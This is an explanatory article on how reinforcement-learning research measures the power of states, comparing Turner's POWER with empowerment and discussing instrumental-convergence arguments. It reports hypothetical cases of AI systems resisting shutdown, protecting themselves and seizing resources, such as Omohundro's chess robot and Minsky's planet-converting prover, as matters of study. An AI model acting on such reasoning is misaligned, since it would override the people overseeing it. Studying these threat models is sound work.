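# Powerful states in reinforcement learning and the concern about power-seeking AI

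## What does it mean to call a state powerful?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program or a robot, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers call a state of the agent's environment powerful when an agent that reaches it can go on to do well under a wide range of possible rewards. Money and freedom of movement give a person this kind of power because they help with most goals. The idea matters to AI safety because it gives a reason to expect machines built for very different purposes to act alike in some ways, such as by staying in operation and gathering resources. Some researchers fear that advanced systems would do these things at people's expense. Others reply that this fear comes from imagining machines as human.

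### A robot at a junction

Researchers usually describe the agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the five parts of an MDP: states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor.

For example, a robot at a junction inside a building might have two doors to choose from. One leads to a charging room, which has exits to a workshop, an office and a garden. The other leads to a cupboard that locks behind the robot. The robot can stay in any room it reaches, and it can move freely between the charging room and the three places beyond, but it cannot return to the junction. Each place is a state, and going through a door or staying put is an action. Every action in this example works with certainty, but in a real building a wheel might slip, and the probabilities would matter.

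The reward function gives each state a number, which the robot collects on every step it spends there. A policy is a rule that sets the robot's action in each state. The discount rate, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A point now counts as 1, a point on the next step as γ, and a point on the step after that as γ². One point on every step for ever, starting now, adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. A small γ makes an agent favour immediate reward. Practitioners commonly choose a value close to 1 so that the agent takes the future into account, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026).

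The optimal value of a state is the discounted reward that an optimal policy collects starting from that state. *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025) describes it as the maximum that any policy can obtain. Suppose the workshop gives one point per step, nowhere else gives any, and γ is 0.9. The robot needs one step to reach the workshop from the charging room, so the optimal value of the charging room is 0.9 × 10 = 9. It needs two steps from the junction, which has an optimal value of 8.1. The optimal value of the cupboard is zero.

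Now suppose the cupboard gives one point per step and the workshop gives three. The cupboard is one step from the junction and the workshop is two, so going through the charging room to the workshop is better only if 3γ > 1, or γ > 1/3. Below that threshold, the optimal policy sends the robot to the cupboard, where it stays locked in. Whether the optimal policy chooses a room with many exits therefore depends on how much later reward counts.

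### What an agent can do from a state

The charging room gave the robot no reward in any of these cases. Its value came entirely from where the robot could go next. This distinguishes a powerful state from a merely rewarding one, such as a dead end that gives a large reward but offers no power.

Suppose nobody yet knows which of four places will give the robot its one point per step. With γ again at 0.9, the optimal values are as follows.

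| The place that pays | Optimal value of the charging room | Optimal value of the cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 9 | 0 |
| Office | 9 | 0 |
| Garden | 9 | 0 |
| Cupboard | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 6.75 | 2.5 |

The charging room does better than the cupboard under three of the four reward functions, and also on average. The cupboard's 10 includes a point that the robot gets for already being there, whatever it does next. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) excludes this present reward from its formal measure, POWER, which is a normalised average of optimal value.

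The measure draws on a prominent view in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Optimal value measures how well an agent can achieve one goal, so its average over many goals measures how well the agent can achieve a range of them. Turner and colleagues define an action as power-seeking, relative to an alternative, if it leads to states of higher power. This definition doesn't depend on motive, so a robot that goes through the charging-room door on its way to the workshop takes a power-seeking action even if the other two exits make no difference to its plans.

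Powerful states are not good under every reward function, although loose summaries of this work sometimes claim that they are good "regardless of the reward function". The fourth row of the table is a counterexample, and shutdown is a starker one. Researchers usually model shutdown as a terminal state, meaning a state that no action can leave. If the reward function rewards only being switched off, that state is the best in the environment. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that if one assumes the agent has this reward function, the terminal state gets the maximum POWER by their own measure.

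The defensible claims are about averages over reward functions or majorities of them, so they must state which reward functions are included. If ten more were added to the table, all of which pay only for sitting in the cupboard, the cupboard would come out ahead by both measures. A result that holds for most possible reward functions is also weak evidence about the one an engineer will actually write, because engineers do not choose reward functions at random.

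### Where the idea comes from

The informal argument is older than the mathematics. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still be harmful. He used "drives" to mean tendencies that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have unless their designers explicitly counteract them. These include tendencies to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves and acquire resources.

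Omohundro's standard example, given in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture in Memphis in March 2008, is a robot whose goal is to play chess. If someone turns the robot off or destroys it, it plays no more games. Actions that allow this therefore score very low by the robot's own standard, and a system that chooses actions by their consequences will choose ones that prevent it. The system has a similar reason to acquire resources, because space, time, free energy and matter are useful for almost any goal. The reasoning doesn't depend on chess, or on whether the system runs on neural networks or theorem provers. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later reduced the part about self-protection to a single conditional sentence.

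Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, credited Omohundro with pioneering the subject and stated the general claim as the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discussed five candidates: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology, and resources.

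He qualified most of them. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. An agent that cannot easily gather raw materials, or turn them into something useful, may gain too little from acquiring more to justify the effort, and one that arrives after equally capable rivals may find nothing left to take. He also argued that a modest goal does not guarantee that an agent will seek few resources. An agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources after making the last one to check its count again and again, as long as the extra checks did not sacrifice anything else it valued.

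Omohundro and Bostrom both assume that the agent is good at choosing actions that serve its goals. Omohundro also argued that advanced systems will come to behave like the rational agents of economic theory, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and end up no better off. Bostrom was less sure that the pressure towards consistency is strong, since an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping some of them. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) also doubts that optimisation must turn every agent into a consistent maximiser, but he adopts the assumption to see what follows from it.

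Tarsney points out that the word "power" plays little explicit role in Omohundro's or Bostrom's paper. Later writers used it to group the separate items on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. On Tarsney's account, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Survival fits this account well. A destroyed agent can influence nothing, so only one distribution is available to it, and with a little idealisation, a surviving agent could have produced that same distribution by doing nothing. Free information fits too, since an agent that learns something can always act as it would have acted in ignorance.

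If "power" just means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, then power is trivially useful and the thesis becomes uninteresting, as the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow observes in a passage that Tarsney quotes. The charging room example avoids this problem only because it describes the room by its doors and connecting rooms, not by its usefulness. Whether a particular position, such as control of a data centre or access to a bank account, helps with most goals is then an empirical question. Real positions also involve trade-offs. The charging room offers three destinations that the cupboard lacks, but it closes off the cupboard, and Tarsney expects that few real choices, if any, will have one option that includes everything the other offers.

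### Useful, pursued, and pursued at people's expense

Bostrom moves from saying that these things would help to saying that agents will probably pursue them within one sentence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these two claims and adds a third, which the fear of catastrophe depends on. The first is that power would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents will pursue it. The third is that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

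Thorstad uses money to illustrate the gaps. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he would not necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Far more people earn salaries than rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world.

For the robot at the junction, the second claim follows almost directly from the first. An MDP puts everything that matters to the agent into the reward function, and an optimal policy by definition takes whichever route yields the most reward. In such a model, Thorstad's scruples would appear as large penalties for harming other people, and robbing the bank would not be optimal under a reward function that included them. His example therefore leaves the mathematics of optimal policies intact, but it casts doubt on two assumptions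 outside it, that an artificial agent will have goals without such penalties and that it will pursue its goals as single-mindedly as an optimal policy does. Thorstad mentions the second as a further difficulty and sets it aside.

How much an agent would give up for power is a separate question. Tarsney considers an option that widens an agent's range of possible outcomes in every direction, as a large stock of some all-purpose resource might. He shows that an agent that maximises expected utility and is not indifferent between all outcomes will accept a small enough risk of a bad result to get that option. This preference for power is stronger than a tie-breaker, but much weaker than a willingness to take any risk for it.

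The third claim also requires that someone be made worse off. The robot's building has no people in it, so the robot takes nothing from anyone when it enters the charging room. Whether one agent's gain is another's loss depends on facts about shared resources and conflicting goals, which are absent from a single-agent environment. Anyone who argues that we should expect catastrophe has to establish those facts separately.

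### Power as a means and as an end

People tend to value their own survival for its own sake as well as for what it lets them do. Bostrom stressed that artificial agents need not. Even an agent designed to place no final value on its own existence would, under a fairly wide range of conditions, have reason to stay in existence because its other goals require it. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge of the kind people feel and sometimes resist. We wouldn't say that people have a drive to file their tax returns, for example, even though most file them to stay out of trouble.

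Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar point with a thought experiment from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine tasked with proving a mathematical conjecture turns the whole planet into computing hardware. The machine searches for the plan most likely to yield a proof, and plans that leave resources to people score lower, even though the machine has no ill will toward anyone.

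Power could also become an end in itself. In one example from Turner, developers reward agents for completing many different tasks, and agents that stay alive, gain resources and form coalitions complete more of them. Training might then produce an agent whose learned objective includes staying alive and gaining resources as well as completing tasks. Turner presents this as an illustration and calls the full scenario around it implausibly specific.

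The two cases can look identical at first and diverge later. For example, a robot rewarded only in the office and a robot rewarded only in the charging room would both leave the junction by the same door. The first would pass straight through the charging room, giving up its central position once that position was no longer useful, while the second would stay there for good.

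## How is the power of a state calculated?

POWER assigns a number to each state of an MDP. Calculating it takes four steps: find the optimal value of the state under one reward function, average that value over a distribution of reward functions, subtract the average reward of the state itself, and multiply by (1 − γ)/γ. In symbols:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × (V(s, γ) − E[R(s)])

Here V(s, γ) is the average optimal value of state s, and E[R(s)] is the average reward for being in s. Turner, Smith and colleagues proposed the measure in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (2019) for environments where each action has only one possible outcome and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. The version Turner and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021 also covers actions with uncertain outcomes and a much wider class of reward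 distributions.

### From optimal value to POWER

The first two steps produced the averages in the table for the robot at the junction, 6.75 for the charging room and 2.5 for the cupboard. Their order matters because finding the best policy for each reward function before averaging the results assumes that the agent knows its reward function before it acts. If the agent had to choose a policy before learning its rewards, and every state's reward came from the same distribution, every policy would have the same expected reward and no state would be more powerful than any other. Options are valuable here because the agent can choose among them once it knows its reward function.

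Turner and colleagues explain the average in practical terms. Suppose an agent receives new tasks drawn from a known distribution and has as much time as it likes between them. If it can travel from any state to any other, it should wait in the state with the highest average optimal value.

Average optimal value has two faults as a measure of power. First, it includes the reward of the present state, like the robot's point for already being in the cupboard. Imagine two entrance halls that lead to the same rooms, one of which gives 10 points to anyone standing in it. That hall's average optimal value is 10 points higher, even though an agent has the same options in both. Subtracting the average present reward makes the two halls equal. The subtraction can change how states rank if their average rewards differ, but not if those rewards are all the same, because it then changes every state's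 value by the same amount.

Second, average optimal value grows without limit as γ approaches 1. For a terminal state with an average reward of 1/2, it is 5 when γ is 0.9, 50 when γ is 0.99 and 500 when γ is 0.999, although an agent stuck there has equally little control in all three cases. Multiplying by 1 − γ fixes this by turning the discounted total into a discounted average per step.

The division by γ corrects for a delay. The optimal value of a state is its present reward plus γ times the value of the best next state:

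optimal value of s = R(s) + γ × (optimal value of the best next state)

After we subtract R(s), everything left carries a factor of γ, because it starts one step later. Dividing by γ removes that factor, and multiplying by 1 − γ gives

(1 − γ) × (optimal value of the best next state).

POWER is the average of this quantity over the reward functions. It is therefore the average reward per step that an optimal agent collects from the next step onwards, with earlier steps counting for more. POWER is on the same scale as the rewards, so if they lie between 0 and 1, it does too.

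In the robot's building, the charging room has a POWER of (0.1/0.9) × 6.75 = 0.75. The cupboard gives one point under one of the four reward functions, so its average present reward is 0.25, and its POWER is (0.1/0.9) × (2.5 − 0.25) = 0.25. Both values equal the fraction of reward functions under which the robot can get the point, which is three of the four from the charging room and one of the four from the cupboard.

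### Two rooms and an off switch

Turner and colleagues' main example is a slightly richer environment. An agent at a junction can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down, and it can't reverse any of these moves. Each room has two states past its entrance. In the right room, the agent can stay in either state or move to the other. In the left room, it can stay in the lower state but must leave the upper one on the next step. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

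An agent that has shut down receives the shutdown state's reward on every later step. It has no choices, so its average reward per step is the average of one random number, which gives the shutdown state a POWER of 1/2.

In the right room, the agent can go to whichever of the two states has the higher reward and stay there, so its reward per step is the larger of two random numbers. The chance that both numbers are below some value x is x × x, or x². The average of the larger number is the area under 1 − x² between 0 and 1, which is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Both states in the right room therefore have a POWER of 2/3, whatever the value of γ.

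The left room takes a little more work. Call the reward of the upper state u and that of the lower state l, and start the agent in the lower state. If l is at least as large as u, the agent stays where it is and collects l on every step. If u is larger, the best it can do is alternate between the two, collecting u, l, u, l and so on from the next step. The discounted total of that sequence is (u + γl)/(1 − γ²), and multiplying by 1 − γ gives (u + γl)/(1 + γ). A single formula covers both cases:

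(the larger of u and l, plus γ × l)/(1 + γ)

When l is the larger number, this reduces to l, as it should. The larger of two random numbers averages 2/3 and l alone averages 1/2, so the POWER of the lower state is

(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

When γ is 0.9, the left room's POWER is about 0.588. This places it between the right room and shutdown, and Thorstad reports the same order. Each room has two states, so counting states would not distinguish them. The left room has less POWER than the right because the agent can collect a high reward in its upper state only every other step.

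That restriction matters more to a patient agent. When γ is close to 0, the lower left state has a POWER of almost 2/3, because only the next step counts and the agent can choose either state for that step. As γ approaches 1, its POWER falls to 7/12, or about 0.583.

These figures are averages over reward functions. Under one in three reward functions, an agent does better in the shutdown state than in the right room, because the shutdown state and the right room's two states are equally likely to have the highest reward.

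An agent that has shut down has a POWER of 1/2 even though it can do nothing, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If rewards ranged from −1 to 1, the shutdown state would have a POWER of 0 and the right room would have 1/3, but the order of the states would stay the same. When each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, the lowest possible POWER is the average reward, and a state has this minimum exactly when the agent can follow only one path from it.

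### How options, delay and reversibility affect POWER

The calculation for the right room extends to any number of options. Suppose the agent can reach any of k states in one step and stay there. It will pick the one with the highest reward. The chance that all k random numbers are below x is x^k, and the area under 1 − x^k between 0 and 1 is 1 − 1/(k + 1). The POWER of the agent's state is therefore

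k/(k + 1).

Under uniform rewards, each new option raises POWER, but by rapidly shrinking amounts. One option gives a POWER of 1/2, two give 2/3, three give 3/4 and ten give 10/11. The second option adds about 0.17, while the eleventh adds less than 0.01, because an agent that already has ten independent chances at a high reward gains little from another.

The POWER of a state also has an upper limit, which is the average, over reward functions, of the highest reward in the environment, because no policy can collect more than that reward on any step. With eight states and uniform rewards, the limit is 8/9. A state's POWER reaches the limit if the agent can get from it to every state in one step, with certainty, and can stay in any of them. In most environments, some states are far away, hard to reach or impossible to stay in, so POWER is below the limit.

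Delay reduces POWER. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* compares a state that offers an immediate choice between two terminal states with one that makes the agent wait one step before choosing among three. The first has a POWER of 2/3. The second has (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4, where the first term reflects the step without a choice and the second reflects the later choice among three. The two are equal when γ is 2/3. The state with the wait has more POWER when γ is higher than that and less when it is lower. A ranking of states by POWER therefore depends on the discount rate.

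The same formula covers longer waits. If a corridor with no side doors takes ℓ steps to walk, the POWER of its first state is (1 − γ^ℓ) times the average reward plus γ^ℓ times the POWER at the far end. If a five-step corridor leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, its first state has a POWER of about 0.598 when γ is 0.9 and about 0.659, which is close to 2/3, when γ is 0.99.

For the same reason, two states have nearly equal POWER if the agent can move from each to the other in one step and γ is close to 1. Suppose one of the two states has more POWER than the other. An agent in the weaker state can always start by moving to the stronger one. At worst, it collects the lowest possible reward on that step, which has a weight of 1 − γ in the average. After that, it can do everything that it could have done from the stronger state. Turner and colleagues show that the gap in POWER is therefore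 at most

(1 − γ) × (highest possible reward − lowest possible reward).

With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap cannot exceed 0.1 when γ is 0.9, or 0.01 when γ is 0.99. The actual gap can be much smaller. For example, when γ is 0.9, the upper state in the left room has a POWER of about 0.579, which is less than 0.01 below that of the lower state.

So for a patient agent, steps that it can easily undo hardly change its POWER. Large changes come from steps that it cannot undo, or can undo only slowly, such as entering a cupboard that locks behind it. In the limit as γ approaches 1, moving can never increase POWER. If the agent can get from one state to another, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second, because the agent can do from the first whatever it can do from the second, after a delay that no longer affects POWER.

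### Power-seeking as a comparison between actions

Even with this last result, very patient agents can still seek power, because a power-seeking action only has to lead to more POWER than an alternative would, even if the agent ends up with less than it had before. When an action can lead to several states, the comparison uses their average POWER, weighted by how likely the action is to lead to each. At the junction, going right seeks more POWER than going left, and going left seeks more POWER than shutting down. A patient agent that goes right permanently gives up the left room and the shutdown state, but its move is still the most power-seeking of the three because the other two would leave it with less POWER.

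A single action can therefore be power-seeking compared with one alternative and not with another. Going left is an example.

Because outcomes are weighted by probability, an action can count as more power-seeking than another even if it is more likely to shut the agent down. Suppose the door on the right is faulty and, with probability p, shuts the agent down instead of letting it through. Using the door then leads to an average POWER of 2/3 − p/6. When γ is 0.9, this is higher than the left room's 0.588 as long as p is below about 0.47. So by the formal definition, using a door with a 40% chance of shutting the agent down is more power-seeking than using a safe door into the left room.

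Few people would use the word that way. The result comes from assuming uniform rewards, which makes the shutdown state as likely as any other to have a high reward, so ending up there is only a modest loss. If the shutdown reward were always 0 and the other rewards were unchanged, shutdown's POWER would be 0, and the faulty door would be the more power-seeking choice only if p were below about 0.12.

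The definition also doesn't determine whether an optimal agent will take the power-seeking action. Turner and colleagues constructed a small environment in which, as γ approaches 1, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3. With uniform rewards, the first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, and the second with a probability of 2/3. Any tendency of optimal policies to seek POWER therefore has to follow from the structure of the environment rather than from the definition.

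### The choice of reward distribution

Changing the reward of one state was enough to change the result for the faulty door. A larger change to the distribution can reverse the whole ranking of states. Turner acknowledges in his thesis that POWER is sensitive to the choice of distribution.

Suppose the only reward function in the distribution gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is shut down and 0 for anything else. The optimal value of the shutdown state is then 1/(1 − γ). Subtracting the present reward of 1 leaves γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives a POWER of 1. Both rooms have a POWER of 0, because an agent that has entered one can never reach the shutdown state. The junction also has a POWER of 1, since the agent can shut down on its next step and POWER includes only rewards from that step onwards. Shutdown and the junction therefore have the highest POWER, and shutting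 down is the most power-seeking of the agent's three choices at the junction.

A less extreme distribution can also give the shutdown state more POWER than the rooms. Suppose a fraction q of the reward functions give reward only for shutdown, as above, and the rest have uniform random rewards. POWER is an average over reward functions, so we can weight the two groups' results by q and 1 − q. The shutdown state's POWER is then q + (1 − q)/2, and the right room's is (1 − q) × 2/3. The shutdown state has more POWER than the right room if q is above 1/7, or about 14%. When γ is 0.9, it has more POWER than the left room if q is above about 8%.

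Turner and colleagues chose to draw rewards independently from a single distribution partly to avoid building in a conclusion like this. In the 2019 paper, they explain that they could not prove much of interest without this assumption, because a suitably tailored distribution could favour any part of the environment. The uniform distribution also has the highest entropy of all distributions over a fixed range, so using it means, roughly, assuming the least about which rewards are likely.

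This neutrality, however, is relative to the list of states the modeller chooses. Suppose a modeller replaces the single shutdown state with three, according to whether the robot switches off standing, sitting or lying down, and gives each its own random reward. A robot that is about to switch off and can choose among the three now has a POWER of 3/4, more than it would have in the right room. The robot is the same as before, but the modeller has assumed that the differences between ways of being off might matter as much as the difference between being on and off. That would be a poor model for most purposes, but the formula for POWER does not exclude it.

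A natural response is to calculate POWER using the kinds of goals that people give to machines. Turner and colleagues considered this in 2019 and suspected that power-seeking would remain common, but left further investigation to later work. Their examples were rewards for cleaning a room, creating a vaccine for a deadly virus and making coffee, none of which a deactivated agent can earn. These examples support the claim that shutdown has low POWER under ordinary goals. They are much weaker evidence about how two positions compare when the machine works in both, as in the left and right rooms.

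The 2021 version's criterion is instead whether a ranking holds for most ways of reshuffling rewards among the states, so it does not depend on one preferred distribution.

### Agents that do not know the best policy

POWER also assumes that the agent can find and carry out an optimal policy for every reward function. People and real machines usually can't. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a lottery. There is a policy under which you pick the winning ticket, so an optimal agent in your position would win. But it would be wrong to say that you have the power to win, because you don't know which ticket to pick.

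They solve this by replacing the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows. They describe the agent by a function that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the policy the agent would follow. The rest of the calculation stays the same. The agent follows that policy, and they find its average reward per step from the next step onwards, then average over the reward functions. If the agent always knows an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER.

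They show what difference this makes in an environment with 10^(10^10) actions (a 1 followed by ten billion zeros). From the starting state, half of the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third terminal state, one leads to a fourth, and all the others lead to a fifth.

An optimal agent has more POWER on the right, where it can choose among three terminal states, than on the left, where it can choose between two. With uniform rewards and γ close to 1, its POWER is 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that has to learn about the environment by trying actions at random will soon find both terminal states on the left and the common one on the right, but it will almost certainly not find the two special actions in any reasonable time. As far as this agent knows, the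 right side leads to only one terminal state. Its own power is 2/3 on the left and 1/2 on the right, so unlike the optimal agent, it has more power on the left.

Whether an action counts as power-seeking therefore depends on whose abilities the calculation uses. When the learning agent goes left, it keeps more of the options that it knows how to use. But an observer who calculated ordinary POWER from a complete map of the environment would classify going left as the less power-seeking move.

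Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, also allow for limited abilities. Their measure of human power accounts for bounded rationality, social norms and a wide variety of possible goals.

An agent can also gain power in this sense by learning, while staying in the same state. At the starting state of the same environment, an agent that knows nothing acts at random whatever its reward function is, and its power is 1/2. Once it has learned how to reach the three easily found terminal states, its power is 3/4. If someone then told it the two special actions, it could choose among all five terminal states, and its power would rise to 5/6.

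## Do other definitions of power rank states differently?

POWER depends on which reward functions go into its average, but other definitions don't require that choice. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions affect what it later observes, without using rewards. Tarsney compares the sets of results an agent can bring about, without giving any state a number. Both approaches put shutdown at or near the bottom, as POWER does with uniform rewards, but they sometimes rank less extreme cases differently from POWER.

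### Empowerment

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, begin by observing that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open. People would also rather be rich than poor, and free than imprisoned. They suggest that these preferences all reflect a wish to be prepared. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is an attempt to measure this preparedness.

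The measure treats the environment as a noisy telephone line. The agent's actions are the message that goes in, and its later observation is what comes out. Mutual information is the amount that one quantity reveals about another, counted in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Empowerment is the greatest possible mutual information between the agent's next n actions and the observation that follows them:

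empowerment = maximum of [H(S) − H(S given A)]

Here S is the observation, A is the sequence of n actions, and H is uncertainty in bits. The difference is large if the agent can reliably produce many different observations. If its actions change nothing that it can observe, its empowerment is zero, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to death.

Empowerment takes the maximum mutual information over all the probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions, so it reflects what the agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. To show why the maximum is needed, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, give the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to the same result. If the agent chose among them with equal probability, the mutual information would be only about 0.08 bits, because the observation would almost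 always be the same. But the agent can produce either of two results at will, and if it chose the remaining action half of the time, the mutual information would be 1 bit.

In a deterministic world, someone who knows the actions also knows the result, so H(S given A) is zero. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can be in after n steps. After one step, the robot can be in any of four places if it starts in the charging room (2 bits), but only one if it starts in the cupboard (0 bits). POWER also ranked the charging room above the cupboard. In a 10 × 10 maze that Salge and colleagues describe, 5-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (about 11 reachable squares) in the most cramped square to 5.52 bits (about 46) in the most open one.

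### The two rooms again

In the environment with two rooms and an off switch, POWER ranks the right room above the left, but empowerment does not distinguish them. An agent in the right room can be in either of two states after any number of steps n, so its empowerment is 1 bit for every n. An agent in the lower state of the left room also has an empowerment of 1 bit, because it can either stay there or wait and move to the upper state on the last step. Both rooms rank above shutdown, which has an empowerment of 0. Empowerment depends only on where the agent can be after n steps, so it does not reflect the fact that an agent in the left room cannot stay in the upper state.

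Turner and colleagues raise several objections of this kind. Empowerment requires choosing n, and its definition doesn't tie n to the agent's discount rate. Empowerment may also fail to converge as n grows. Suppose an agent alternates between a hall and whichever of two side rooms it chooses. Starting from the hall, its empowerment is 1 bit if n is odd and 0 if n is even, however large n becomes. POWER does converge as γ approaches 1. With uniform rewards, its limit in the hall is 7/12.

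Empowerment can also be equal in two states that give an agent different amounts of control. Suppose an agent passes through one of two intermediate states and then settles in one of two final states. In one version, its first choice determines the final state, while in the other it chooses the two states independently. Empowerment is 1 bit in both versions for every n, although only the agent with independent choices can always get the better reward at each stage. With uniformly distributed rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER is about 0.617 in the first version and 0.667 in the second.

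Turner and colleagues accept that empowerment could be adjusted to handle such cases, perhaps by measuring the agent's influence on its whole path instead of its final state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a version that does this, which in a deterministic world equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the fixed horizon with a random stopping time and measures the agent's influence on its state at that time. The chance of continuing at each step is γ, so the discount rate sets the timescale. Both versions rank the right room above the left, as POWER does.

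| Measure | Right room | Left room, lower state | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER, uniform rewards, γ = 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.5 |
| Empowerment, final state after n steps | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Empowerment, whole path over 3 steps | 3 bits | 2.32 bits | 0 |
| Empowerment, random stopping time, γ = 0.9 | 0.76 bits | 0.30 bits | 0 |

The rooms therefore tie because of a flaw in the original n-step formula, not in the information-theoretic approach itself. Turner and colleagues still consider POWER better suited to MDPs, because its definition uses optimal value.

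### What empowerment takes for granted

The main attraction of empowerment is that it needs no reward distribution, which is why Salge and colleagues call it task-independent. They also call it local, because an agent can calculate it from the effects of its next few actions, and universal, because the same formula applies to money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium.

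However, the formula needs a list of the observations that the agent can tell apart, and this list can change the ranking of states. Salge and colleagues describe an agent on a grid with a box that it can push. If the agent senses only its own position, every square has the same empowerment. If it also senses the box's position, the squares near the box score higher, although the agent can't do anything new. When the box is fixed in place, sensing it makes no difference, and the squares around it score lower because it blocks the way.

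Empowerment has the same problem as POWER with the three ways to switch off. A robot that can switch off standing, sitting or lying down has an empowerment of about 1.58 bits if its sensors distinguish the three positions, more than the 1 bit it would have in the right room. Empowerment counts every distinguishable observation equally, so it still depends on an assumption about what matters.

A long enough horizon can also remove all differences between states. In a 10 × 10 maze, an agent with 100 steps can reach every square from every other, so empowerment is the logarithm of 100 everywhere. POWER also becomes nearly equal across states that a patient agent can move between freely.

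Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that empowerment, a measure of influence, can be much higher when a person can achieve none of their possible goals than when they can achieve any one of them. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. In the first setting, the person can flip one of seven switches or none on each step, but the switches don't affect any of the goals. Eight choices on each of three steps produce 512 possible paths, so empowerment is 9 bits. In the second setting, the switches are frozen and the person can attain any of the four goals. The possible paths differ only in which goal the person reaches and when, or in whether they reach one at all. That makes 13 paths, so empowerment is about 3.70 bits.

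POWER avoids this result only if the reward functions it averages over don't depend on the switches. If every arrangement of the switches gets its own random reward, a patient agent has more POWER with the switches than with the four goals. Averaging over reward functions lets the modeller include knowledge of which differences matter, but the modeller has to supply that knowledge.

In less contrived environments, the measures agree more often. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which an agent takes one action and the outcome is uncertain. They compared empowerment with a measure like Heitzig and Potham's, which scores a state by how well a person could attain each of several goals from it. The average rank correlation was 0.58, so the two measures ordered about four in five pairs of states the same way. These environments favoured agreement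 because every outcome was also a possible goal.

Ji and colleagues prove a partial link between empowerment and reward in worlds with finitely many states, where each state's reward is drawn independently with an average of zero. An agent that learns the rewards and then picks the best of its available behaviours will, on average, collect at least a fixed multiple of the information that those behaviours convey. High empowerment therefore guarantees some ability to adapt to new rewards, but not necessarily more than a state with lower empowerment offers.

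To show this, Ji and colleagues compare a state with two reliable options and a state with three less reliable ones. Suppose the two options always work, while each of the three has an 80% chance of leading to its intended terminal state and a 10% chance of leading to each of the other two. Empowerment is higher for the reliable pair, at 1 bit compared with about 0.66 bits for the unreliable three. With uniform rewards, POWER is slightly higher for the three, at 0.675 compared with 0.667 for the pair. Noise lowers empowerment more than POWER here because an agent that misses the best of three states may still land in the second best.

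Even the guarantee can fail when states vary continuously. An agent might be able to produce a vast number of distinguishable results so close together that any smoothly varying reward is almost the same for all of them. For example, an agent could control the exact positions of dust particles in a room without gaining much.

### Doorways and shared values

Reinforcement-learning researchers looked for generally useful states well before anyone defined POWER. In 2002, Menache, Mannor and Shimkin published a method that finds bottleneck states, such as a doorway between two halves of a building, and steers the agent towards them. That same year, Foster and Dayan studied the structure that value functions for different tasks share, and in 2015 Schaul and colleagues trained a system to learn this structure. Turner and colleagues interpret the shared structure as a sign that some states are valuable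 under many reward functions.

Ji and colleagues connect this research with empowerment. In their grid worlds, when γ is 0.95, adding a narrow opening moves the point of highest empowerment from the middle of the grid to the opening. An agent there can quickly reach different regions by committing to a direction. In a grid where a key unlocks extra areas, an agent that maximises their version of empowerment fetches the key before going to the middle.

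An agent that maximises empowerment would then stay in such a place even if it had work to do elsewhere. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent will not seek out a goal state with low empowerment. It resembles the robot rewarded only in the charging room in this respect.

### Tarsney's sets of options

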